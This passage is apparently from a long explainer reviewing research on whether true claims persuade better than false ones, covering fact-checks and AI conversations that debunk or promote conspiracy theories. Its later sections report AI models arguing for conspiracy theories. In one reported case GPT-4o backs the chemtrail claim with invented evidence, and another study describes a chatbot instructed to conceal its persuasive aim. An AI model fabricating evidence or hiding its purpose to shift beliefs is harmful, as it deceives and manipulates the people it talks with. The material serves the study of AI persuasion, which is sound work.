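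The gap was smaller in later studies. Coppock and colleagues randomly assigned people to read nothing, a falsehood, or a falsehood followed by a fact-check. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) used the same three conditions with 10,600 people.

| Study | Scale | Effect of the falsehood | Effect of the correction | Correction relative to falsehood |
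|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* | 5-point | under 0.07 | at least 0.59 | over 8 times |
| Coppock and colleagues | 100-point | 4.3 | 10.5 | 2.4 times |
| Porter and colleagues | 4-point | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.8 times |

Corrections had a larger effect than falsehoods in all three studies, but this is weak evidence that they did so because they were true. In the election study, the 10.5-point effect compares people who read both the falsehood and the correction with people who read only the falsehood. Part of that effect therefore came from undoing what the falsehood had done minutes before. Compared with people who read neither, those who read both were about 6 points less convinced of the false claim, which is only modestly larger than the 4.3 points by which the falsehood alone raised belief.

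Many participants would also have heard the falsehoods already, because researchers chose claims that were spreading widely. In the ten-country study, 51 per cent of people in the control condition agreed that the Gates Foundation stood to make enormous profits from COVID-19 vaccines. Reading the claim again could hardly have raised agreement much, whereas the correction was probably new to most people. A falsehood that nobody had heard before might have a much larger effect.

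The two kinds of text also differed in quality. Coppock and colleagues describe the false items as short and simple, and the fact-checks as offering details, evidence and logical reasoning. The fact-checks came from PolitiFact, a professional fact-checking organisation, and carried its logo and a graphic with a verdict such as "Pants on Fire". Participants had therefore just read the answer when they were asked whether the claim was accurate. An experiment that compared a tweet supporting the truth with a long, well-sourced article supporting the falsehood might reverse the result.

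Corrections may be detailed because there is more detail to give in support of a true claim. This is close to Aristotle's view that true things are easier to prove, and it may be right for honest writers. But a writer who is willing to invent evidence can give as much detail as anyone, and none of these studies included one who did so to match the fact-checks.

False information can be effective when it targets a belief that people have not examined much. In two experiments in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people who read misinformation estimated the scientific consensus on climate change to be weaker than people who did not, by about 7 points in one experiment and about 9 in the other.

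Outside the laboratory, falsehoods may benefit from being short. In the election study, falsehoods affected all kinds of people about equally, but fact-checks had larger effects on people who scored high on measures such as enjoyment of thinking. These people also spent longer reading the fact-checks. Coppock and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference, because a fact-check works only on people who read it, while a false headline takes a second to absorb.

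### What corrections leave unchanged

The effects of corrections fade. Coppock and colleagues could still detect 66 per cent of the original effect after a week and 50 per cent after more than two weeks. In the four-country study, about 40 per cent remained after two weeks. The ten-country estimate was 39 per cent, but that result might have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Coppock and colleagues also cite a study of COVID-19 corrections whose effects did not persist in either the United States or Britain.

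Coppock and colleagues could not measure whether the effects of the falsehoods faded faster or more slowly. They thought it unethical to leave people misinformed, so they corrected every falsehood at the end of the first session. Their follow-ups could measure only the lasting effect of a falsehood and its correction together.

Some falsehoods might survive a decisive refutation because its effect fades. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the myth that he was born abroad. Nyhan reports that belief in his American birth rose immediately but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. People had seen the certificate once, while politicians and commentators they trusted went on repeating the myth. Many people never see a correction. Before the 2016 American election, of those who read an article from an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had examined,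 only 3 per cent also read the fact-check.

A corrected falsehood can also keep influencing people who remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers recalled the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked what might have caused the toxic fumes.

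The usual explanation is that readers need some cause for the fumes, and the retracted claim about paint is the only one they have. Corrections therefore tend to work better when they supply another cause, such as evidence of arson. A person can rate "there was paint in the closet" as false on a belief slider and still reason as if it were true, so the slider alone would overstate how well the correction worked.

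Corrections have even less effect on attitudes. In the election study, neither falsehoods nor fact-checks moved feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by more than half a point on a 100-point scale. In the ten-country study, neither detectably affected willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine, though the study was too small to rule out modest effects. Carey et al. (2024) describe mixed evidence on confidence in elections. In one study, fact-checks of specific fraud claims did not raise overall confidence in American elections, but in another, corrections of Donald Trump's false claims increased confidence in the 2020 election.

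Some of this stability is reasonable. A voter who dislikes a politician for twenty reasons and learns that one of them is false still has nineteen others. If single facts change attitudes so little, single falsehoods should also have little effect, which is what the election study found.

Nearly all these corrections were a page or less of text that a person read once. In a conversation, an AI can respond to the particular reasons a person gives, so the effects may be larger and last longer.

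### Real evidence and invented evidence

Correction experiments show that people shift their beliefs towards the evidence they are given. The researchers had almost always made sure that this evidence was genuine. Participants could rarely check it, and they may have accepted it because it resembled information that is usually true.

One correction in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study explained that Marmite is made of yeast extract, that vegetarians can eat it, and that according to the BBC it is a by-product of brewing beer. Suppose the researchers had instead written a paragraph of the same length claiming that Marmite is made of beef extract, and cited an invented BBC report. An American who had never seen a jar would have had little reason to believe the true paragraph over the false one. A reader like this who is willing to accept corrections can be misled in the same way.

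A better measure would be truth discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. An intervention that lowers belief in everything can look successful in a study that asks only about false claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested several ways of fighting misinformation on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who rated both true and false claims. Participants doubted more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones.

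Telling people to check for themselves doesn't reliably stop them from believing false claims. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* asked some participants to search online before judging recent news articles, and others to judge the same articles without searching. Searching could make people more likely to believe the false articles. A search for the wording of a false story may turn up more pages that repeat it, and a reader who counts those pages as independent evidence will become more confident in the story.

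## Why do conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

People who believe the same conspiracy theory often have different reasons for it, so a written correction may answer reasons that a particular reader never had. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues collected the arguments that 112 Americans gave for the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the country's ethnic make-up. Claims that only one person made accounted for 60 per cent of the total, which left too many different claims for any fact-checker to address on one page.

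Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had achieved little for this reason. A language model might do better, because it can draw on information about almost any theory and respond to whatever reasons a person gives. They tested this in a 2024 study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

Participants described a theory and their reasons, then rated their belief in a one-sentence summary, as in the later experiments where the AI argued for either side. In this study, however, only people who gave a rating of 50 or above counted as believers, and the AI always argued against the theory. The survey software gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the theory. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds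 of words long. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21 per cent among people who discussed their theory with the AI and by 1 per cent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the belief scale. In the second, belief fell by 19 per cent and 3 per cent respectively, a difference of 12.3 points. Just over a quarter of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most did not come to reject it.

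These are large effects for such a short conversation. Costello and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 0.16 standard deviations for earlier methods of countering conspiracy theories, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in their own experiments. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage somewhat. All participants started in the upper half of the scale, which narrows the spread of ratings, so the same change in points equals more standard deviations.

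The change also lasted. Both ten days and two months after the first experiment, average belief among the people who had discussed their theory was about the same as straight after the conversation. By contrast, the written corrections that Coppock and colleagues tested lost about half their effect in little more than two weeks.

Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. Participants in the first experiment rated fifteen well-known theories before and after the conversation. The average rating of theories a person had initially believed fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group. Part of that difference remained two months later. The AI had not discussed most of these theories, so specific counterevidence can't explain the change. People may have learned something general about weak evidence or just become more doubtful. The result fits either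 explanation because all fifteen theories were false.

Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims the AI made in example conversations about eleven kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

An AI that debunks a conspiracy theory offers facts, but it is also polite, fluent, long-winded and apparently impartial, and any of these might change people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested several versions of the conversation, each with one feature changed. The first experiment used GPT-4 and included 1,290 believers, whose average starting belief was 81.8.

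| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argues with reasons and evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI has instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
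| Abstracted Summary | The sentence that participants rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate their belief before they set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The Abstracted Summary and Belief-First Rating versions changed only how the researchers measured belief. In the original procedure, the sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so someone could lower their rating because they had given up one piece of evidence, while remaining just as sure of the theory. The Abstracted Summary version removed that possibility, and belief fell as much as before. The Belief-First Rating version addressed the concern that writing out one's evidence might distort the first rating, and it also made no detectable difference.

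The Concise version tested whether the AI reduces belief simply by overwhelming people with text. Its conversations contained about half as many words as the baseline and a third fewer factual claims, but the effect showed no sign of being weaker.

The Overt version gives some evidence about whether people discount what an advocate tells them. Participants in the baseline version read that the AI was neutral, while those in the Overt version also read that it would try to talk them out of their belief. People who take into account that persuaders select their evidence should give less weight to facts from an open persuader than to facts from a neutral source. Participants discounted the open persuader's facts little or not at all, although those in the baseline version could presumably tell from the AI's first reply which side it was on.

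Only the No Facts version clearly weakened the effect. Its instructions prohibited the AI from using counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking or any other reasoning to persuade people, but still required it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. In this version, 5.7 per cent of the people who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it, compared with 16.5 per cent in the baseline version.

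The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. The Overt result, for example, is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 6 points weaker than the baseline to 2 points stronger. The other features may therefore contribute something, but there is strong evidence that the effect can be large when any one of them is missing.

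A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the effect requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and by 1.4 after a control conversation. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 per cent of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 100 per cent. Mercier thought that written arguments fail largely because nobody replies to the reader's objections. The single message may have worked because participants had already written down their reasons, so it could answer many of their objections in advance.

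### What the AI said when it could not use facts

Costello and colleagues had another language model rate the AI's opening messages for sixteen persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. They also extracted every specific factual claim from the conversations.

Without facts, the AI used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 for the other versions. It built about as much rapport as the baseline AI did, so a lack of rapport can't explain why it persuaded so few people.

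Comparing individual conversations showed the same pattern. Belief fell a further 4.9 points when messages scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence, and a further 3.2 points when they scored higher on citing sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made almost no difference. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment because the strategies were not randomly assigned within each version. For theories that are easier to refute, the AI may have offered more evidence and people may also have been readier to change their minds.

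Participants' own explanations also suggest that the content of the AI's arguments reduced their belief. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts, logic and answers to their particular claims, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not fallen complained of bias, or of too little depth or evidence. But people do not always know what changed their minds, and the question asked what they had found persuasive about the AI's *comments*, which encourages answers about content.

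If evidence is what reduces belief in conspiracy theories, people who think that beliefs should follow evidence ought to change their minds more. Costello and colleagues tested this with unpublished data from the first 2024 experiment, and found that the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase on a scale of open-minded thinking. Participants answered that scale about twelve days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

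The No Facts version doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because its instructions also ruled out logical argument and the AI could no longer answer what people had told it. Someone who has just typed out three pieces of evidence and receives a story about kindness in reply may feel that the AI is dodging the question. A cleaner test would let the AI respond to each reason using logic but no new information.

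Participants gave the AI's case modest weight, even when it used facts. In the baseline version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. Someone whose belief fell by that much has treated the entire conversation as evidence only 1.8 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. A good rebuttal of the claim that NASA staged the moon landings should count for much more. Responses varied widely, with some people abandoning their theory and others not changing their belief at all.

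### Does it matter that the speaker is a machine?

People might give in to a chatbot because they think machines are objective, or because admitting an error to a machine is less embarrassing than admitting it to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested these explanations with 955 participants. All of them talked with GPT-4o, but the instructions led half to believe it was an AI and told the other half that they were talking to an "expert".

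Neither the label nor instructions to write in a more human style made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points across the versions. In the expert group, 45 per cent of people later wrote something showing they had taken the speaker for a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

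Some participants had no conspiracy theory to discuss, so they discussed another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief in these claims fell by only 5 points. Conspiracy theories are therefore not especially resistant to this kind of argument, and may be easier to shift than other mistaken beliefs.

Later evidence suggests that labelling a chatbot as an AI can make it less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

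Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. If some of them grew suspicious because the conversation hadn't impressed them, leaving them out would exaggerate the advantage of the human label. But the difference could also be real. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is health, and have become warier of chatbots in general since the earlier experiment.

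Trust also matters somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but it was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment, people who had reason to think the chatbot was politically biased rated it less persuasive.

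In these two experiments, hiding that the arguments came from an AI either made no difference to the debunking effect or strengthened it. If AI debunking worked because people defer to machines, hiding the AI should have weakened the effect, so these results don't support that explanation.

### Beliefs with roots in prejudice

Most participants in the early experiments could give up their theory without losing much. The most common subject in 2024 was the assassination of President Kennedy, which happened before most participants were born. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case because they are centuries old and people may believe them out of hostility, regardless of the evidence.

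Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that the Rothschild or Soros families manipulate world events. They instructed the AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding people. Belief fell 13.1 points more than in a control group that discussed working from home. This effect is similar to those found for other conspiracy theories.

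Another group had the conversation about working from home and then read a short message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message gave no arguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, so the message alone lowered it by roughly 4 points. That is close to the 3.8-point fall in the No Facts version, where the AI also disagreed without giving evidence. Disapproval alone apparently has a small effect, whether because people take it as a hint about the truth or because they give the answer they think the researchers want. Facts and arguments account for most of the rest of the fall in belief.

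Debunking did not change the average participant's feelings towards Jews, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. Correcting political falsehoods rarely changes attitudes. Conspiracy theories about Jews may be different because they accuse a whole group of serious wrongdoing, so someone who stops believing the accusation loses a main reason for the hostility.

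The effect lasted less well than in 2024. Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of the participants again after five or six weeks and estimated that 49 per cent of the original change in belief remained. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, and had risen only to 70.3 by the follow-up. The effect shrank mostly because the control group's ratings had fallen in the meantime. The conversation was somewhat less effective for people who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

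### Raising doubt by asking questions

Facts may not be the only way to weaken a conspiracy belief. In street epistemology, one person asks another how they came to a belief and how reliable that method was, without arguing against the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot called Chip that used some of its techniques.

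Chip ran on GPT-4 and had instructions to ask one question at a time and never to evaluate the answers. It asked people where their belief had come from, what reservations they had and how they would view evidence against it. One participant, who thought the financier Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered to protect his associates, replied that undeniable proof would change their mind. Chip then asked about the person's assumptions, whereas a debunking AI would have presented evidence.

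Other participants did not use the chatbot. They wrote down their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, their reservations about one, or their reservations about an ordinary statement, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Belief fell in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly, so neither the chatbot nor the topic seems to have mattered much. On a scale from 0 to 10, the conversation with Chip lowered belief in conspiracy theories by only about 0.06 points more than written reflection lowered belief in statements about food.

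Part of the fall in belief may also be regression to the mean, because Meyer and colleagues picked the belief each person rated closest to 8 out of 10. No group rated a belief twice with nothing in between, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Questions might be a gentler way to reach people who distrust anyone offering facts, and a chatbot that asserts nothing can't pass on false information. But in this study, the third of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies showed no significant change. In the 2024 debunking experiments, belief still fell by 9 points among the 10% of participants with the highest general belief in conspiracy theories. The two studies recruited and measured people differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

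This kind of questioning also gives truth no obvious advantage. Almost nobody can fully justify their belief that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and patient questions about how they know it might leave them less sure. Meyer and colleagues warn that someone could use such a chatbot to weaken true beliefs. Facts seem more likely to favour truth, because they bear on whether a claim is true and not just on how much a person knows about it.

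### Facts that persuade and facts that are true

These experiments show that evidence and reasoning persuade people. People often take them as evidence that truth persuades, but in almost all of them the AI argued for the true side, so those experiments did not compare true claims with false ones.

Suppose the difference between the baseline and No Facts versions, about 7 points, is what evidence contributes when the AI argues for the truth. The truth advantage also depends on how much evidence contributes when the AI argues for a falsehood, which these experiments did not measure. If evidence contributes 7 points there too, it gives truth no advantage, but if it contributes only 2, it gives truth an advantage of 5 points.

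The AI's claims suggest that either explanation could be right. In one conversation, it explained that the Apollo astronauts' flag had a horizontal rod along the top to hold it out. Someone who thinks the flag was waving in the wind can look at the photograph again and see that the explanation fits. In another, it cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the claim that steel reached up to 1,000°C. Few readers would know whether the true figure was 600°C or 1,400°C. Claims like the first may give truth an advantage because they account for something the believer has already noticed, but claims like the second would probably persuade just as well if the AI had made them up.

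An AI can persuade people before the facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes debunking conversations held soon after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. In the days after the attempt on Trump, the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about it, although the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives. The AI presumably had to rely on general reasoning, for instance about how far to trust early rumours. That may be good advice, but if one of the theories had later turned out to be correct, the same conversation would have moved people away from the truth.

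The 2024 study does offer a small hint that argument favours truth. About 26 participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, and the AI had the same instructions to argue against it. Costello and colleagues found no significant fall in belief in these cases, and this result differed significantly from the result for other theories. But the estimate was extremely imprecise, ranging from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The AI may also have conceded that the conspiracy was real, in which case the study didn't properly test its arguments for the false side. A proper test would require the same AI to argue for false theories as hard as it had argued against them.

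## What happens when the AI argues for the conspiracy theory instead?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in 2026. Their first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, so that it would argue for a conspiracy theory as readily as against one. According to an automated check of its first replies, the model tried to persuade people in the assigned direction in 97 per cent of bunking and 98 per cent of debunking conversations.

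Among the 1,092 participants, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points on average and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The AI was therefore slightly more persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy theory (a truth advantage of −1.5 points), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Removing the safeguards made little difference. A second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Chance could again explain truth's 1-point advantage.

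One participant in the second experiment gave a rating of 49, or about as likely as not, to the claim that the government spreads chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the claim and backed it with invented evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant was writing that "we need to stand up to people in power" and rated the claim at 99. Few participants' ratings rose nearly that much. After a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the falsehoods, this participant's rating was 10.

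Bunking also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed, and debunking lowered it. The 2024 debunking study had likewise found that doubt spread to other theories. The bunking result suggests that people who change their minds about one cover-up also change their estimate of how common cover-ups are. This is a simpler explanation than the one the 2024 result might have supported, that people had learned to recognise weak evidence. Revising that estimate is sensible if the first change of mind was justified, but otherwise one false argument can make several beliefs less accurate.

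### Undecided participants

Starting everyone near the middle of the belief scale avoids comparing believers with sceptics and leaves room for belief to move both ways. Someone who starts at 80 can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20, so an experiment on believers would favour debunking.

To screen participants, a language model judged whether each person's description of a theory showed real ambivalence. Anyone who failed received feedback and one more attempt. The people who passed were mostly white, and their average age in the first two experiments was 59.

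One drawback of this choice is that the results describe people who had not found the evidence on either side convincing. Someone who knows why jet engines leave trails of condensation is probably not undecided about chemtrails, so would not have chosen that theory. The screening therefore tends to keep people from being tested on the subjects they know about, where truth should have the largest advantage. Participants also chose their own theory, so the AI only had to defend falsehoods that its listener already found half plausible. A false claim picked at random would often be harder to defend.

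Undecided people may also be easier to persuade of anything. Jones and colleagues suggest that people with low initial confidence may know little about a subject, which would make them easier to sway towards true and false claims alike. For debunking, however, there is little sign that undecided people are easier to move. The believers in *Just the Facts* moved roughly as far as undecided people did after talking with GPT-4o. Even believers who considered their theory very important to their understanding of the world fell by 8 points on average when the AI could use evidence. (The studies recruited people differently and used different models, so this comparison is rough.)

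There is no matching evidence for bunking. Costello and colleagues leave to future research whether an AI can make sceptics doubt their view or strengthen believers' convictions. If a sceptic who starts at 10 is as easy to move as a believer who starts at 80, the equality found among undecided people would hold more widely. But the sceptic might have good reasons that a false argument cannot easily overcome, in which case truth would have an advantage that this design cannot detect.

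### Results with newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time, all with their normal safeguards. One model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory whichever side it was assigned, and belief fell by 14 points even in its bunking group. The table shows the other three alongside the two versions of GPT-4o.

| Model | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | Truth advantage |
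|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

On average, Claude, Gemini and Grok moved people about 20 points in each direction. The effects were larger than GPT-4o's, but the newer models may not be the only reason. The conversations also lasted nearly twice as long, the models wrote at least twice as many words, and the participants were about eleven years younger than those in the first two experiments. Whatever the cause, persuasiveness increased about as much for the false side as for the true side.

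Although the average difference between bunking and debunking is close to zero, Claude was better at bunking and Gemini was better at debunking. Costello and colleagues call these differences fairly small, but Gemini's 9-point gap is more than a third of its debunking effect. Judging by the published margins of error, both gaps are somewhat larger than chance alone would usually produce, although such gaps are less surprising when several models are compared. Part of Gemini's gap may also be because it did not argue for the theory in 12 per cent of bunking conversations. The truth advantage may therefore depend on which AI is arguing, and the next model may not be equally persuasive both ways.

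The third experiment was the clearest exception to the overall pattern. In it, a truth constraint reduced GPT-4o's bunking effect by about two-thirds and left its debunking effect nearly unchanged. Debunking also produced more of the very large shifts, a difference the averages don't show.

Costello and colleagues also estimated how far the AI could swing different people, by adding the expected movement from bunking to the expected movement from debunking. The total was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 in the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while political views made no reliable difference. The swing also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, an American military site that features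 in many UFO stories.

### Better ratings for the AI that misled people

After the conversation, participants rated the AI. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the bunking AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also rated the bunking AI as more collaborative and as providing more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). They considered the two about equally unbiased. The second experiment produced the same pattern.

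Trust in AI rose whether the AI argued for or against the conspiracy theory, but it rose more when the AI argued for it, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. In the second experiment the difference was similar in size but could have been due to chance. Participants rated their trust before they learned in the debriefing that the AI might have made things up.

(One sentence in the paper states that ratings pooled across all four experiments favoured debunking. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts both the paper's discussion and the results of the first two experiments.)

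Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked the bunking AI because it agreed with them. Participants had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the bunking AI supported their judgement while the debunking AI challenged it. Other research also shows that people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic (excessively agreeable) AI 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one, and were more inclined to use the sycophantic AI again.

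Agreement is probably only part of the explanation. Participants in the first bunking experiment started at 55 on average, barely above the midpoint, and had given reasons for doubt as well as belief. The bunking AI therefore contradicted people almost as much as the debunking AI did.

Agreement alone also doesn't easily explain the bias ratings. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, who saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If the debunking AI had seemed like an opponent, people should have rated it as more biased than the bunking AI, but they did not. Checking whether participants who started below 50 preferred the debunking AI would test the agreement explanation directly.

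Costello and colleagues' other explanation is surprise. Most people have already heard that the moon landings were real, so an argument that NASA staged them is more likely to contain something new. Information that violates expectations may also seem more valuable.

Fabricating evidence may also have contributed. An advocate can seldom find a real document that makes exactly the point they want, but can invent one as specific and damning as the argument requires. Participants who considered the bunking AI's arguments stronger may have been right in the sense that the arguments would have been stronger if the facts had been real.

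Being better liked did not make the bunking AI noticeably more persuasive. This fits the political experiments, where attitudes changed because the facts presented were one-sided, while people's enjoyment came from having their views validated. The extra trust may matter more in later conversations, because people who trust AI more are easier to persuade. A chatbot that misleads someone could therefore leave them slightly more open to the next chatbot.

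### How strong is the evidence that both sides persuade equally?

Costello and colleagues conclude that people have no inherent resistance to an AI that misleads them, because they found no significant difference on average between bunking and debunking. But an experiment that is too small or too noisy can miss a real difference. Given the margins of error, the truth advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +1 points in the first experiment and from −1.7 to +3.6 in the second. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a truth advantage of about −0.3 points, with a plausible range of about −2 to +1.5.

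For GPT-4o and undecided people, this makes a truth advantage of 5 points very unlikely, but an advantage of 1 point is quite possible. In the earlier example, where an honest advocate had room for five facts and the listener took them at face value, truth had an advantage of only 0.4 points, which experiments of this size could not detect. The true uncertainty is also larger than the margins of error because there was no control group.

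Some of the change in belief may have had nothing to do with the quality of the arguments. In the debunking experiments, an AI that disagreed without giving evidence lowered belief by about 4 points. If deference to the AI accounts for 4 of the 12 or 13 points by which bunking and debunking each shifted belief, any truth advantage has to come from the remaining 8 or 9.

Some of the theories were true, but too few to hide much of a truth advantage. Suppose the AI moves people 5 points further when it argues against a false theory than when it argues for one, and 5 points further when it argues for a true theory than when it argues against one. With 91 per cent of the theories false, 2 per cent true and no advantage either way for the rest, the experiment would still show a truth advantage of about 4.5 points.

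A more serious concern is that conspiracy theories may be unusually easy false claims to argue for. True claims have the greatest advantage when one fact or a few sentences can settle the question, as in the bat-and-ball problem. But a conspiracy theory is about a secret, so its defender can explain missing evidence as part of the cover-up. The debunking AI can show that a particular piece of evidence is weak, but it can rarely prove that nobody hid anything. If AIs were equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories, that would not show that they were equally persuasive for and against false claims about, say, the boiling point of water on a mountain.

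Testing for a truth advantage also means comparing true and false claims with other things equal, and here they were not. The bunking AI had newer material and a more welcome message. If these helped it to persuade people, equal average effects would mean that truth had an advantage of its own that roughly cancelled them out. But real falsehoods are often new and welcome too. Researchers should try to remove the effect of novelty if they want to know whether truth is intrinsically more persuasive, but leave it in if they want to know how dangerous a deceptive chatbot is.

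### When people know that the AI has a side

Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but nobody told them beforehand that it had instructions to argue for one side. A listener can allow for how an advocate selects facts only if she knows the speaker is an advocate.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI changes how persuasive it is. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. The label probably made no difference because at least 98 per cent of people in every group recognised that they were talking with an AI.

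A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its aim. Support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants reported arguing against the chatbot more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave it any sooner.

By contrast, the simpler warning in the Overt version of *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect, though a moderate effect remains possible. The two warnings also differed, since learning that a chatbot was ordered to conceal its purpose gives people a better reason to distrust it than learning only that it will argue with them. Opinions about policy may also respond differently from beliefs about what happened.

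Disclosure would create a truth advantage only if it weakened false arguments more than true ones. This could happen if suspicious listeners examined each argument more closely and found more faults in the false ones. But they might instead halve the weight they gave to everything the AI told them, in which case bunking and debunking would each move people about 6 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit both possibilities, because policy questions have no agreed true side. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat the bunking experiment and show the AI's instructions to a random half of the people in each group.

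## Is there a truth advantage on questions with known answers?

Quiz questions avoid most of the problems that make conspiracy theories an awkward test of a truth advantage. In February 2025, Liu and colleagues gave 888 Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some people worked alone, while others exchanged messages with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A follow-up with 559 people used DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how persuasive AI is today, but they are more useful for showing how to measure a truth advantage.

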